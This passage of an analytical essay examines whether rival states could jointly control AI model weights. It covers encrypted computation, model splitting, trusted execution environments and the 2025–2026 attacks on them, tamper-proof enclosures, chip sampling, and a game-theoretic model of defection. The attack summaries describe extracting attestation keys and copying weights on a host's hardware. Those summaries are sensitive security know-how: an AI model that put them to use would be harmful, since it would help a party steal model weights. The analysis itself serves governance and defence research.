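| Ma and colleagues | MPC, two parties | BERT-large, 340 million | 3.0 seconds to read 128 tokens |
| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic, one A100 | Llama-3-8B, 8 billion | 5.2 minutes per token |
| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic, one H100 | GPT-2 small, 124 million | 9 minutes per token |
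| You and colleagues | Homomorphic, eight H100s | Llama-3-8B, 8 billion | 25 seconds to read 128 tokens |

Unlike the other systems, Kanpak and Unat's keeps the whole process encrypted. In the others, the user decrypts the model's scores after every token, picks the next token and sends it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat's server picks the token without learning which one it is, so the user can go offline until the answer is complete. This would be a drawback for joint control if the keyholders wanted to be able to stop an answer halfway. Decrypting each token would give them a veto at every step and, by Kanpak and Unat's measurements, would save the server about 2 per cent of its time.

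The homomorphic figures in the table understate the computation needed for joint control for another reason. In these systems the server holds the weights in readable form, and the encryption hides only the user's text. Fan and colleagues state that their system does not protect the weights. Rivals need the weights hidden, so they would have to encrypt them too. Every multiplication by a weight would then involve two encrypted numbers, which takes substantially more computation, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026).

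Even without this overhead, an answer of 500 tokens at 5.2 minutes each would take 43 hours. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and 5,000 tokens would take 18 days. The most capable models also have many more than 8 billion weights. Two states might accept such delays for an occasional short verdict that both wanted from a model neither could hold alone. The methods would have to become thousands of times faster for ordinary use. They are improving quickly, but the gains so far are much smaller than that.

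### Training on secret weights

Training normally leaves complete, readable weights on somebody's machines, so running a model under MPC helps only if nobody kept a copy. The safest solution would be to train the model on shares or encrypted data from the start.

No one appears to have trained a large language model in this way. In 2018, *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* estimated that MPC multiplies the computation by more than 24 and homomorphic encryption by more than 1,000, and ruled both out for training large networks. Researchers had by then trained models on small datasets such as handwritten digits and breast cancer records. The methods have improved since, but training takes many more calculations than answering a question. At 24 times the work, a three-month training run would take six years on the same chips.

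### Giving each party part of the model

Model splitting was that paper's answer. It described two parties, Alice and Bob, who train an image-recognition model together. Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Each training step has five parts:

1. Alice runs an image through the first layer.
2. She sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to Bob.
3. Bob runs the remaining layers, compares the result with the correct label, and works backwards to find how each of his weights should change.
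4. He sends Alice the corresponding corrections for her layer's output, called gradients.
5. Alice uses them to adjust her own weights.

All the arithmetic is ordinary, so this takes hardly any more computing than normal training. Either party can stop the model during training or afterwards by not replying. Unlike a share of a secret, each part of a split model contains useful information. If Bob has every layer except the first, he might be able to train a new first layer with much less computing than a whole model would take.

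*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* calls this the model completion problem and measures its difficulty as a ratio. The ratio divides the amount of training the incomplete model needs to reach a given level of performance, using the fastest retraining method available, by the amount the original model needed to reach that level. A ratio of 1 means the stolen part is worthless, and a ratio near 0 means splitting gives no protection.

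Suppose the original training reduced a model's error from 10 to 2. Recovering half of that progress means reaching an error of 6. If the original training took 1,000 steps to reach that error and Bob's retraining takes 50, the hardness at this level is 0.05. Because the ratio uses those 1,000 steps rather than the length of the full training run, it can be higher for partial recovery than for full recovery.

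The researchers trained several models, reset one layer of each to random values and retrained it with full access to the training data. Two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, needed about 40 per cent as much training as the first time to regain their original performance. They often reached lower levels of performance much faster, especially ResNet50, which has shortcuts that carry information past each group of layers and make any single layer less important. Language models have similar shortcuts.

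The number of missing weights had little effect on how hard they were to replace. The researchers built wider and narrower versions of AlexNet, which differed in total number of weights by about a factor of ten, and found no significant difference in hardness. The kind of layer and its position mattered more. In one game-playing system, for example, the early layers were harder to replace than the later ones.

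Game-playing systems were also harder to complete than image recognisers. A system that has lost a layer plays badly, so it has to gather useful experience again. Retraining became much easier when the researchers let the damaged system use stored records of the original's games. Developers train current language models partly by trial and error, so two rivals who split one would need to guard the records of that training as well.

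The 40 per cent figure is an upper limit on the difficulty, since the researchers tried only four retraining methods and thought it likely that much faster ones exist. Their attacker also ignored the activations Bob receives from Alice at every step, which are a valuable source of information. If her layer only multiplied 1,000 inputs by fixed weights, and Bob knew the images, he could calculate all her weights exactly from about 1,000 suitable examples.

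A more basic weakness is that having to spend 40 per cent of the training cost would stop a thief with little money, but hardly a rival state that could afford the whole training run. The cost also falls over time. If the computation needed for a given level of ability drops by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of the original cost becomes about 13 per cent after one year. Splitting a model can therefore delay a rival that leaves the agreement, but not stop it permanently.

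### Parts that stop fitting together

Splitting also fails if one party steals the missing parts. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) addresses a version of this problem in which many volunteers train and run a model over the internet, each holding a block of layers called a stage. An attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until they had copied every stage.

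The defence is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. A model with two stages that each multiply by a single number can illustrate it:

| | First stage | Second stage | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| After multiplying and dividing by 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 15 |
| After multiplying and dividing by 4 | 24 | 0.625 | 15 |

At each change, the holder of the first stage picks a random number, multiplies that stage by it and sends the number to the neighbour, who divides the second stage by it. Both then delete the number. The two stages together still multiply by 15. But if an attacker copied the first stage in the second row and the second stage in the third row, the copies together would multiply by 6 × 0.625 = 3.75.

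In a real model, the random number is a random matrix. For a model with a billion weights, the matrix has 2,048 rows and columns, so nobody could guess it. To join parts from different times, an attacker needs the combined effect of all the changes in between. Someone present at one change learns only that change, and a mandatory wait prevents anyone from moving between neighbouring stages quickly enough to follow them all.

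Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two small language models and found that their ability to predict text was practically unaffected. A change every 30 seconds made the models about 3 per cent slower and took 10 per cent more memory. A change every 100 training steps added 1.6 per cent to the training time. These overheads are tiny compared with those of MPC, but they come from simulations on a single machine, so delays on a real network would depend on its connections.

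The researchers also joined mismatched stages and tried to repair the resulting model with further training. At first, it performed about as badly as a model with random weights. Restoring it took at least 60 per cent of the computation needed to train it from scratch. The figure for one missing layer was 40 per cent, but the models and tests were too different for a direct comparison.

How likely an attacker is to collect matching parts depends on how many machines they control. Let p be the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages, and T the number of periods between changes. The attacker needs every stage within three consecutive periods, and the chance of ever managing this is approximately

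(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

If the attacker controls one machine in a thousand and there are 20 stages with ten copies of each, the chance that the attacker succeeds within a million 30-second periods (nearly a year) is less than one in 10²⁴. Without the changes, the attacker would almost certainly succeed.

This calculation assumes that the attacker controls very few of the machines and that most participants are honest. Two rival states would each hold about half the model, which is too large a share for the approximation. The exact calculation gives each state roughly a 7 per cent chance of seeing all 20 stages in any three periods, if there is one copy of each stage and the system reassigns machines at random every period. States would avoid random assignment and keep fixed halves. Neither would then receive the other's stages in normal operation, so the changes would protect only against theft.

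Even there, the changes help only if Alice's spies have to steal Bob's half piece by piece over several periods, much as replacing key shares defeats a thief who steals them gradually. Alice can save a copy of her own half after every change, so if her spies steal all of Bob's half at once, it will fit one of her copies.

An attacker may also be able to calculate the missing link between old and new parts. If the same input passes through the model at two different times, an attacker who sees the activations at the same point both times can often use ordinary algebra to work out the combined effect of the changes. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent among volunteers. A state with a recognised right to use the model every day might find it easier to submit the same input twice.

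A model that nobody can assemble is hard to inspect. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method hinders safety evaluations and could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a shutdown. Two states could agree to combine their parts for a safety test, but that would create the full copy they were trying to avoid. They could test the model's answers without combining the parts, but they would learn less about how the model produced them.

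### Keeping one small part under guard

The parties can divide a model unevenly. In bottlenecked inference, each party runs most of the model on its own chips, while one small but necessary part stays in a data centre that both of them monitor. Every token has to pass through this part, so inspectors can count the requests, compare them with the agreed limits, and cut off a party that exceeds them. They need to guard one building instead of every data centre in both countries.

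The connection would not need to carry much data. In the billion-weight model that Long and colleagues tested, the activations for one token are 2,048 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes. Delay matters more, because the model must finish each token before starting the next. If a round trip to the data centre takes a tenth of a second, each conversation can advance by at most ten tokens a second. Petals, an existing system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has reached 6 tokens a second with 70 billion weights, though it is not designed to keep the model secret.

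Choosing which part to guard involves a trade-off. A guard who holds the last layer can read the model's answers and block forbidden ones. But the last layer is comparatively easy to copy through a model's outputs, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 with a limited number of queries to commercial models. A guard who holds a middle layer sees only activations, which are hard to interpret, so the guard could limit how much a party used the model but would know little about what the party used it for.

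The guarded part also has to be difficult to replace. The 2018 experiments offer little reassurance, because networks with shortcuts easily recovered much of their performance after losing a layer. A party using the model would see all of the guarded part's inputs and outputs, and could train a substitute to imitate it. The inspectors might notice if this took an unusual number of requests, but they would have more trouble detecting it if the party used records saved from years of permitted use.

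Guarding more layers would make a substitute harder to train but the data centre larger and more expensive. Alternatively, the two states could hold the guarded layer as secret shares and run only that layer under MPC. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so if an encrypted layer takes an equal share of the 5.2 minutes that Yu and colleagues report for the whole model, one layer would take about ten seconds per token. A 500-token answer would then take around 80 minutes instead of 43 hours, which is still slow, and keeping the weights secret would add to that time.

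Without such encryption, the guarded layer exists in readable form on machines inside some country's territory. If the host government copied the layer once, it could combine the copy with the rest of the model on its own chips and would never need the data centre again.

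## Whether locked chips hold against the state that houses them

Computing on encrypted weights is still too slow for ordinary work, so two states that wanted to run a large model jointly would have to decrypt the weights inside a chip. Their shared control would then depend on whether the chip can protect its contents from the state that houses it.

### From a key in the chip to a released share

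Suppose states A and B hold a model's decryption key under a 2-of-2 rule and agree to run the model on a server in A. With a trusted execution environment, the unlocking would go roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, the chip's maker sets microscopic fuses that give the chip a unique secret. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the maker certifies the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software has the maker's signature. It refuses to run anything else.
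3. The chip sets up a protected area, encrypts that area's memory with keys the server's operator never receives, and loads the software A and B have agreed on.
4. The chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs a report containing it. This is called attestation. The report also includes a fresh random number from each state, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report, and a new public key created inside the protected area.
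5. A and B each check the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, each state encrypts its key share with the new public key and sends it.
6. The software combines the shares, decrypts the weights and answers questions. Only the answers leave the protected area.

Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration, built with the startup Mithril Security, of a similar arrangement with a single owner. The owner leased a model to a borrower, who ran it on Intel processors but could not read its weights. The owner received reliable usage figures and could switch the model off. The demonstration was not ready for real use, because the processors were slow and it still lacked defences against some hardware attacks.

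*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one maker's system, notes that attestation proves which code the chip loaded, but not that the code is correct. If the agreed program had a hidden command that printed the weights, its fingerprint would still match and the report would still be valid, so A and B would have to examine the program before approving it.

Attestation also does not show where the server is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the user noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

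### What chips sold in 2026 protect

Intel sells two kinds of trusted execution environment for its processors, SGX and TDX, and AMD sells one called SEV-SNP. Nvidia extends the protected area of these processors to its AI chips.

In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the available confidential computing systems did not yet support jobs spread over several AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation supports such jobs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), it protects the weights in the processor, in the AI chips' memory and on the fast links between the AI chips in a system. The chips release the keys for a session only after the attestation checks succeed. The paper does not list the networks between servers as protected, and the largest training runs also need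 those networks.

Outsiders have little chance to check how this protection works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Users must also trust the maker of the main processor. For AMD, according to the guide to SEV-SNP, this means trusting that the company put no backdoor in the silicon, kept its root keys safe and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so a Chinese keyholder would have to believe that they could resist pressure from the US government.

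### A processor in a sealed box

The guarantee processor is meant to be easier to trust. In Petrie and colleagues' design, it sits between an AI chip and the rest of the world and can read everything that goes in or out. It could encrypt a finished model so that only certain other devices could decrypt it. Its design would be public, so auditors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

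A sealed enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor and the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests running a conductive mesh through the walls, because cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties. Other sensors would detect radiation or abnormal temperatures and voltages, and a battery would keep them working while the device was unplugged. If the device detected tampering, it would erase its secrets, including the key that signs its reports, and could also permanently disable the AI chip. The tamper sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the erasure remotely.

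A simpler enclosure would only show that someone had opened it. This can deter a state that wants to hide its cheating, but not one that has decided to break the agreement openly, so a lock on future use needs an enclosure that erases or disables its contents when opened.

Cooling and repairs make any such box difficult to build. A single Nvidia B200 chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the box needs air or liquid cooling that doesn't leave a way in for tools. The hardware also breaks down often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected stops. Engineers could not open a sealed box to replace a part, so manufacturers might have to build in spare chips.

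Smaller devices that store cryptographic keys have used such enclosures for decades. In April 2025, only four products held the highest rating under the main US standard for these devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* nevertheless says that a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

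### Thousands of small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the lock across the whole chip. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data. A block would work as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and its function is disabled.
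2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the keyholders.
3. If they approve, the keyholders sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the function stops until a new licence arrives.

A block that checks signatures needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Disabling one block would gain an attacker very little, because to use the chip they would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the delicate circuits beside them. In the main design, the blocks also contain no secret to steal, because checking a signature requires only a public key. Different blocks could use different signature schemes in case someone breaks one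 of the schemes.

The number of signatures could burden joint keyholders. In one estimate, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If each licence needed its own threshold signature, rival states would have to run an automated signing service together continuously, and nobody could review individual requests.

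Ansari points out that the blocks have no common enclosure, so each is physically exposed. A guarantee processor is easier to shield, but it creates a single point of failure. Manufacturers could combine the two. Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion and no state backing, and treats stopping a hostile government as a more ambitious goal. The blocks control only whether a chip runs, so they could enforce an operating licence but would not keep a model's weights secret from the chip's owner.

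### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Earlier work put the cost of equipment for physically attacking trusted execution environments at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that a hobbyist could do it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. They first disclosed their attack in October 2025, after two others, WireTap and Battering RAM, which used devices costing $50 to $1,000 according to Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025).

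*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), presented in September 2026, describes a newer attack that uses a small, cheap device that takes minutes to install. Two other attacks from 2026 required no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that one, Fabricked, worked every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the other, which extracted the root secret behind attestation from an older AMD server chip.

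| Attack | What failed | Access needed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, October 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with older memory | Physical | $50 to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's attestation | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation | Control of the host's software | None (software only) |
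| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, May 2026 | Root secret for attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan chips | Software only | None (software only) |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, plus control of the server | Low |

The loss of the attestation keys is the most serious result for joint control. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign reports for unprotected software. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI programs outside any protected area. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

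According to The Hacker News (2025), the chipmaker AMD said it had no plans to release a defence against TEE.fail because physical attacks were outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and Intel took the same position. There was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside research.

Chipmakers cannot easily fix the underlying weakness. Intel indicated that no software update could change how its current processors encrypt memory, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix requires new hardware. Intel's older design for personal computers protected memory better but could cover only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that protection to cover a terabyte. Large models need the larger capacity, so keyholders cannot simply return to the older design.

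### When the attacker owns the building

These attacks matter less to an ordinary cloud customer than to a rival state. The customer mainly fears hackers and dishonest staff, and the cloud company has commercial reasons to keep strangers away from its servers. According to the guide to SEV-SNP, users need not trust the company that runs the machine's software, but they must trust whoever physically hosts the machine, usually the same company, not to tamper with it.

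In the example of states A and B, A hosts the servers, so its engineers can practise on identical machines and then work on the real ones for months. If they extract an attestation key, they can use an unprotected computer to send B a report that passes B's checks. B then releases its key share, and A gets a complete, readable copy of the weights, even though both states consented as the 2-of-2 rule requires. On commercial hardware available in 2026, B should therefore assume that unlocking the weights in A's data centre means giving them to A.

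Chuang and colleagues report that users of these systems have responded by checking where the hardware is. Some verify that a server is in a secure data centre. A stricter approach is to release secrets only to particular processors in buildings known to be safe. These checks help a company that trusts its cloud provider, but they don't protect B from A if the server is in A's data centre, because A controls the server however well guarded the building is.

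The two states could guard the building together, which would make months of careful laboratory tampering difficult. A's army could always remove the guards, but the enclosures would then face a hurried seizure and would have to erase their secrets before anyone got inside. Nuclear locks raised the same problem, and Kennedy's science adviser thought protection against seizure was their hardest task.

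### Chips that two blocs could trust

Even a well-guarded chip is useless to B if A designed it with a hidden flaw. Two security processors that must agree, one from each bloc, would guard against this, but both sides must also trust the mechanism that compares their outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting that mechanism with nested enclosures, each designed and made by a different bloc. An attacker from A who knew how to open A's enclosure would still have to get through B's.

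Each bloc could instead make the enclosures for the other's chips. It would want them to be as strong as possible because they would restrain its rival. Countries outside both blocs could trust a device with parts from each, as long as the blocs did not collude.

Two processors protect the rules better than they protect the weights. The AI chip must hold the weights in readable form while it runs the model, and a flaw in the chip could expose them without causing the processors to disagree. The chip is also far larger and harder to inspect than the processors.

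Hidden flaws can enter in the factory as well as in the design. Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of supervision:

- Chipmaking machines produce only the approved design unless an international representative authorises a change.
- Staff from each bloc and security cameras watch the factory continuously.
- Chips go to randomly assigned testing sites, run by someone other than the manufacturer.
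- Finished devices travel in packaging that shows tampering, and buyers receive a random selection, so nobody can arrange to buy a particular batch.

In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that rivals can ever establish enough trust in a complex chip. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which doesn't visibly change the layout and which even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal.

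Cankaya would have each state rely only on its own processors. Glass splitters copy the data entering and leaving a data centre, and both states can inspect the splitters because they contain no electronics. The inspecting state receives only fingerprints of the data. It can later pick some at random, and the host must supply the matching data to a sealed room on the host's site, where processors from both states repeat the computation. No result leaves the room unless the processors' results match. A rigged processor could still leak a single bit by causing a mismatch, so the states would agree on how many mismatches to tolerate.

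This system also needs guards and inspections, but it could use equipment that already exists. B could check what A's computers had done but could not withhold a model from A, because A would have the weights throughout. The system therefore suits an agreement based on verification better than one based on joint custody.

### Testing one device in a thousand

The last layer of factory supervision is to take a small random sample of finished devices and examine them thoroughly, including by imaging the chips in detail. If inspectors test a fraction p of all devices, and an attacker has compromised n of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is

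1 − (1 − p)^n

Aarne and Petrie use the example of testing 1 device in 1,000 when 1,000 are compromised. Each compromised device has a 0.999 chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all 1,000 escape is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.37, so the inspectors pick at least one with a probability of 63 per cent. (Their footnote calls the formula the probability that none is sampled, but the figure they give is for at least one.)

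| Compromised devices | Chance that at least one is tested |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

These figures assume that the test always detects a compromised device. If it misses half of them, the effect is the same as testing 1 device in 2,000, and the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 falls to 39 per cent. Sabotage of the kind Cankaya describes could make the miss rate much higher.

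### One chip or thousands

Sampling works well against a state that wants to break a limit on large training runs, because such a run needs thousands of chips. Meta used 16,000 for Llama 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 less powerful ones for its V3 model. If a state secretly compromised that many chips, inspectors would probably find at least one in their sample. The state could also tamper with the chips after delivery, but this would be slow. If a skilled team needed a day for each chip, ten teams would take more than four years to unlock 16,000. During that time, inspectors could visit at random, and the chips could log every period without power, which the owner would have to explain.

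A thief who wants the weights may need only one compromised device. If that device can produce a false attestation report, the keyholders will send it the key that decrypts all the weights. Testing 1 device in 1,000 has only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the compromised one.

The sampling formula also shows how quickly this risk grows with the number of devices that can access the key. If each of 1,000 devices independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being breached, the probability that at least one is breached is again 63 per cent. One breached chip would barely weaken a limit on training, but it would be enough to expose the weights. Keyholders can reduce the risk by unlocking a model on as few devices as possible, though this also limits how much they can use it.

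Some rules fall between these two cases. Aarne and Petrie note that a few compromised chips would be enough to run a forbidden model or slightly retrain an existing one on a small scale. A large number of chips also offers little protection against a flaw in their software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a state which found such a flaw might be able to exploit it across all its chips. Petrie uses several different block designs on each chip partly to defend against this.

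Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, and need not be impossible to defeat. That standard is reasonable for limits on training, because a run takes weeks or months and the other states may discover the tampering in time to respond. It is too weak for shared custody of weights, because the host may have copied them before an inspector finds the opened enclosure.

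## Whether a party gains by leaving the arrangement

A state that can defeat its locks still has to decide whether to. Breaking out might give it a decisive lead in AI, but would also start an unrestrained race that could end badly for everyone. Aarne and Petrie compare these outcomes in a simple model of two rival states or blocs.

### When cheating pays

In the model, each state either keeps to the agreement or secretly breaks it. Once the other state notices, it abandons the agreement too, and the two race until one of them dominates or a catastrophe ruins both. Four quantities decide the outcome:

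- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation. Aarne and Petrie set it to 1 and measure everything else against it.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A U(W) of 2 means that a state values dominance twice as highly as cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over an AI system.
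- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to break the agreement goes on to win, if no catastrophe intervenes.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Cooperation lasts if a state expects less from cheating than from cooperating:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie's main example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first defector has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning, since 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74. If U(W) is 2, the threshold drops to 56 per cent. A defector who is caught immediately has no head start and wins about half the time, so at this lower threshold even a small head start would be enough to break the agreement.

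| U(W) | P(doom) | Cooperation lasts if P(W\|D) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The figure of 0.1 for P(doom) has some support from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 0.1 because an unrestrained race should be more dangerous than the average future and could also cause a war. Their value of 1.5 for U(W) is closer to a guess. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one that was content with its present position would put it near 1. Aarne and Petrie chose a value in between, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

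### A mistake in the published threshold

Aarne and Petrie state that if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), cooperation is stable no matter how likely the cheat is to win. This does not follow from their inequality. If the cheat is certain to win, P(W|D) is 1, and the condition for stable cooperation becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

| U(W) | Published threshold, 1/U(W) | Correct threshold, 1 − 1/U(W) |
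|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The published threshold is too cautious when U(W) is below 2, but it can make an unstable agreement look safe when U(W) is above 2. For example, if U(W) is 4 and P(doom) is 0.3, the agreement counts as stable under the published rule, but a party that cheats with only an even chance of winning expects 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4, which is more than cooperation offers. The mistake does not affect the limits of 0.74 and 0.56, which come directly from the inequality.

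Even the correct threshold probably overstates how well fear of catastrophe deters parties from leaving an agreement. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with an overwhelming lead could slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety. P(doom) would then fall as P(W|D) rose, but the model treats the two as independent.

### Unequal states and the price of defeat

The assumption that losing is worth nothing favours cooperation. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably rather be dominated by a human rival than destroyed by an AI system. If losing is instead worth 0.5, half as much as cooperation, the limit on P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to 0.61 when U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. When U(W) is 2, with the same P(doom), the limit falls from 0.56 to 0.41, and cheating then pays even without a head start.

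The model also gives both states the same payoffs, though rivals rarely have the same amount to gain. In the earlier example of two states dividing 100 units, the leader holds 65 and the laggard 35. If the winner would take 95, victory is worth about 1.5 times as much as cooperation to the leader and 2.7 times as much to the laggard. At a P(doom) of 0.1, the leader gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 76 per cent, while the laggard needs only 41 per cent. The laggard therefore has more reason to cheat, although it is also less likely to win.

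A strong leader may refuse to join. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, a U(W) of 1.5 and a P(doom) of 0.1, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the agreement. The leader would join if it thought P(doom) was above 0.17. If it didn't, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make cooperation more valuable to the leader.

### Escaping the lock and keeping the veto

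Binding rules can be worse than verification because they may give a cheating party a larger head start. Suppose A and B have both fitted their AI chips with guarantee processors that block large training runs, and any change to the rules needs both signatures. A finds a software flaw that frees all its chips at once. B soon detects the forbidden training, but it can't lift the limit on its own chips without A's signature.

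B proposes new rules that would lift the limit for everyone, but A refuses to sign. Extending the old rules keeps B bound, and letting them expire locks B's chips altogether. The veto was supposed to protect each state from the other, but it now protects A, which cheated, and B has to find its own way to unlock its chips while A trains.

If this gives A a 90 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.22 and the agreement fails. Under inspection alone, B could start its own training as soon as it discovered the violation. If that reduced A's chance of winning to 55 per cent, cheating would be worth 0.74 and A would do better to cooperate. The percentages are only illustrations, but Aarne and Petrie expect A's chance to be lower under inspection alone. They add that the advantage would be smaller if A had to tamper with each chip by hand.

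A state can study its own chips for flaws, keep whatever it finds, and decide later whether to cheat. Aarne and Petrie treat leaving as a single yes-or-no choice, though they note that such private research falls between cooperation and defection. Each side would have a defensive reason to do such research, because the worst position is to be the only one without a way out.

An emergency rule could let the other approvers change the rules without the signature of a state they had caught cheating. This might work with five approvers, though a hostile majority could use a false accusation to push a member out. If there were only two, either state could escape joint control by accusing the other.

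Verification carries its own danger because, if the agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately start the most dangerous kinds of training. In the model, a higher P(doom) makes states more reluctant to leave. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the limit from 0.74 to 0.83 when U(W) is 1.5. An agreement that rests on fear of catastrophe may last longer, but its collapse would be more dangerous.

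### If a few hours are enough

Verification would not deter cheating if a few hours of unrestricted use were enough to disable a rival's defences or its AI projects. With a 95 per cent chance of winning, cheating would be worth 1.28 under the main example's assumptions. Some states might even risk a catastrophe to win.

Aarne and Petrie thought this implausible, but it is easier to imagine for a finished model under joint custody than for a limit on training. A state that breaks a training limit still has weeks or months of computation ahead of it, while a state that extracts a readable copy of a locked model can use it the same day.

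Locking chips with shared keys helps here only if the locks are slow to break. A sealed enclosure that takes a team a day to open would prevent a party from suddenly freeing thousands of chips. If a software flaw let that party free them all overnight, the lock would fail as fast as an inspection agreement and would also leave the other party's chips restricted.

A shorter head start would also become more valuable if AI systems sped up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without additional chips or people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses past trends to estimate whether this could happen. AI systems would have to take over more kinds of research task and also do each task with less compute. The range of tasks seems to be growing fast enough, but efficiency is improving at close to the minimum rate. Each doubling of cumulative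 research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and a factor of 2 is needed to sustain the acceleration. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the paper's simulations, but the inputs are too uncertain to treat this figure as a forecast. Even if the acceleration sustained itself, it might take far longer than a few hours, but it could turn a lead of weeks into one that a rival could not close.

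### How fast a locked model becomes cheap to rebuild

A party can also leave without breaking any lock, by training an equivalent model on chips that have none. States that trained the first model together would already know how to train another. They would mainly need compute, and the amount required for a given level of ability falls as algorithms improve.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. To measure how much extra compute improves ability, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the training method stayed the same. Leading models improved faster than their compute could explain. The researchers attributed the rest to better algorithms, which by their central estimate cut the compute needed for a given ability to a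 sixth each year.

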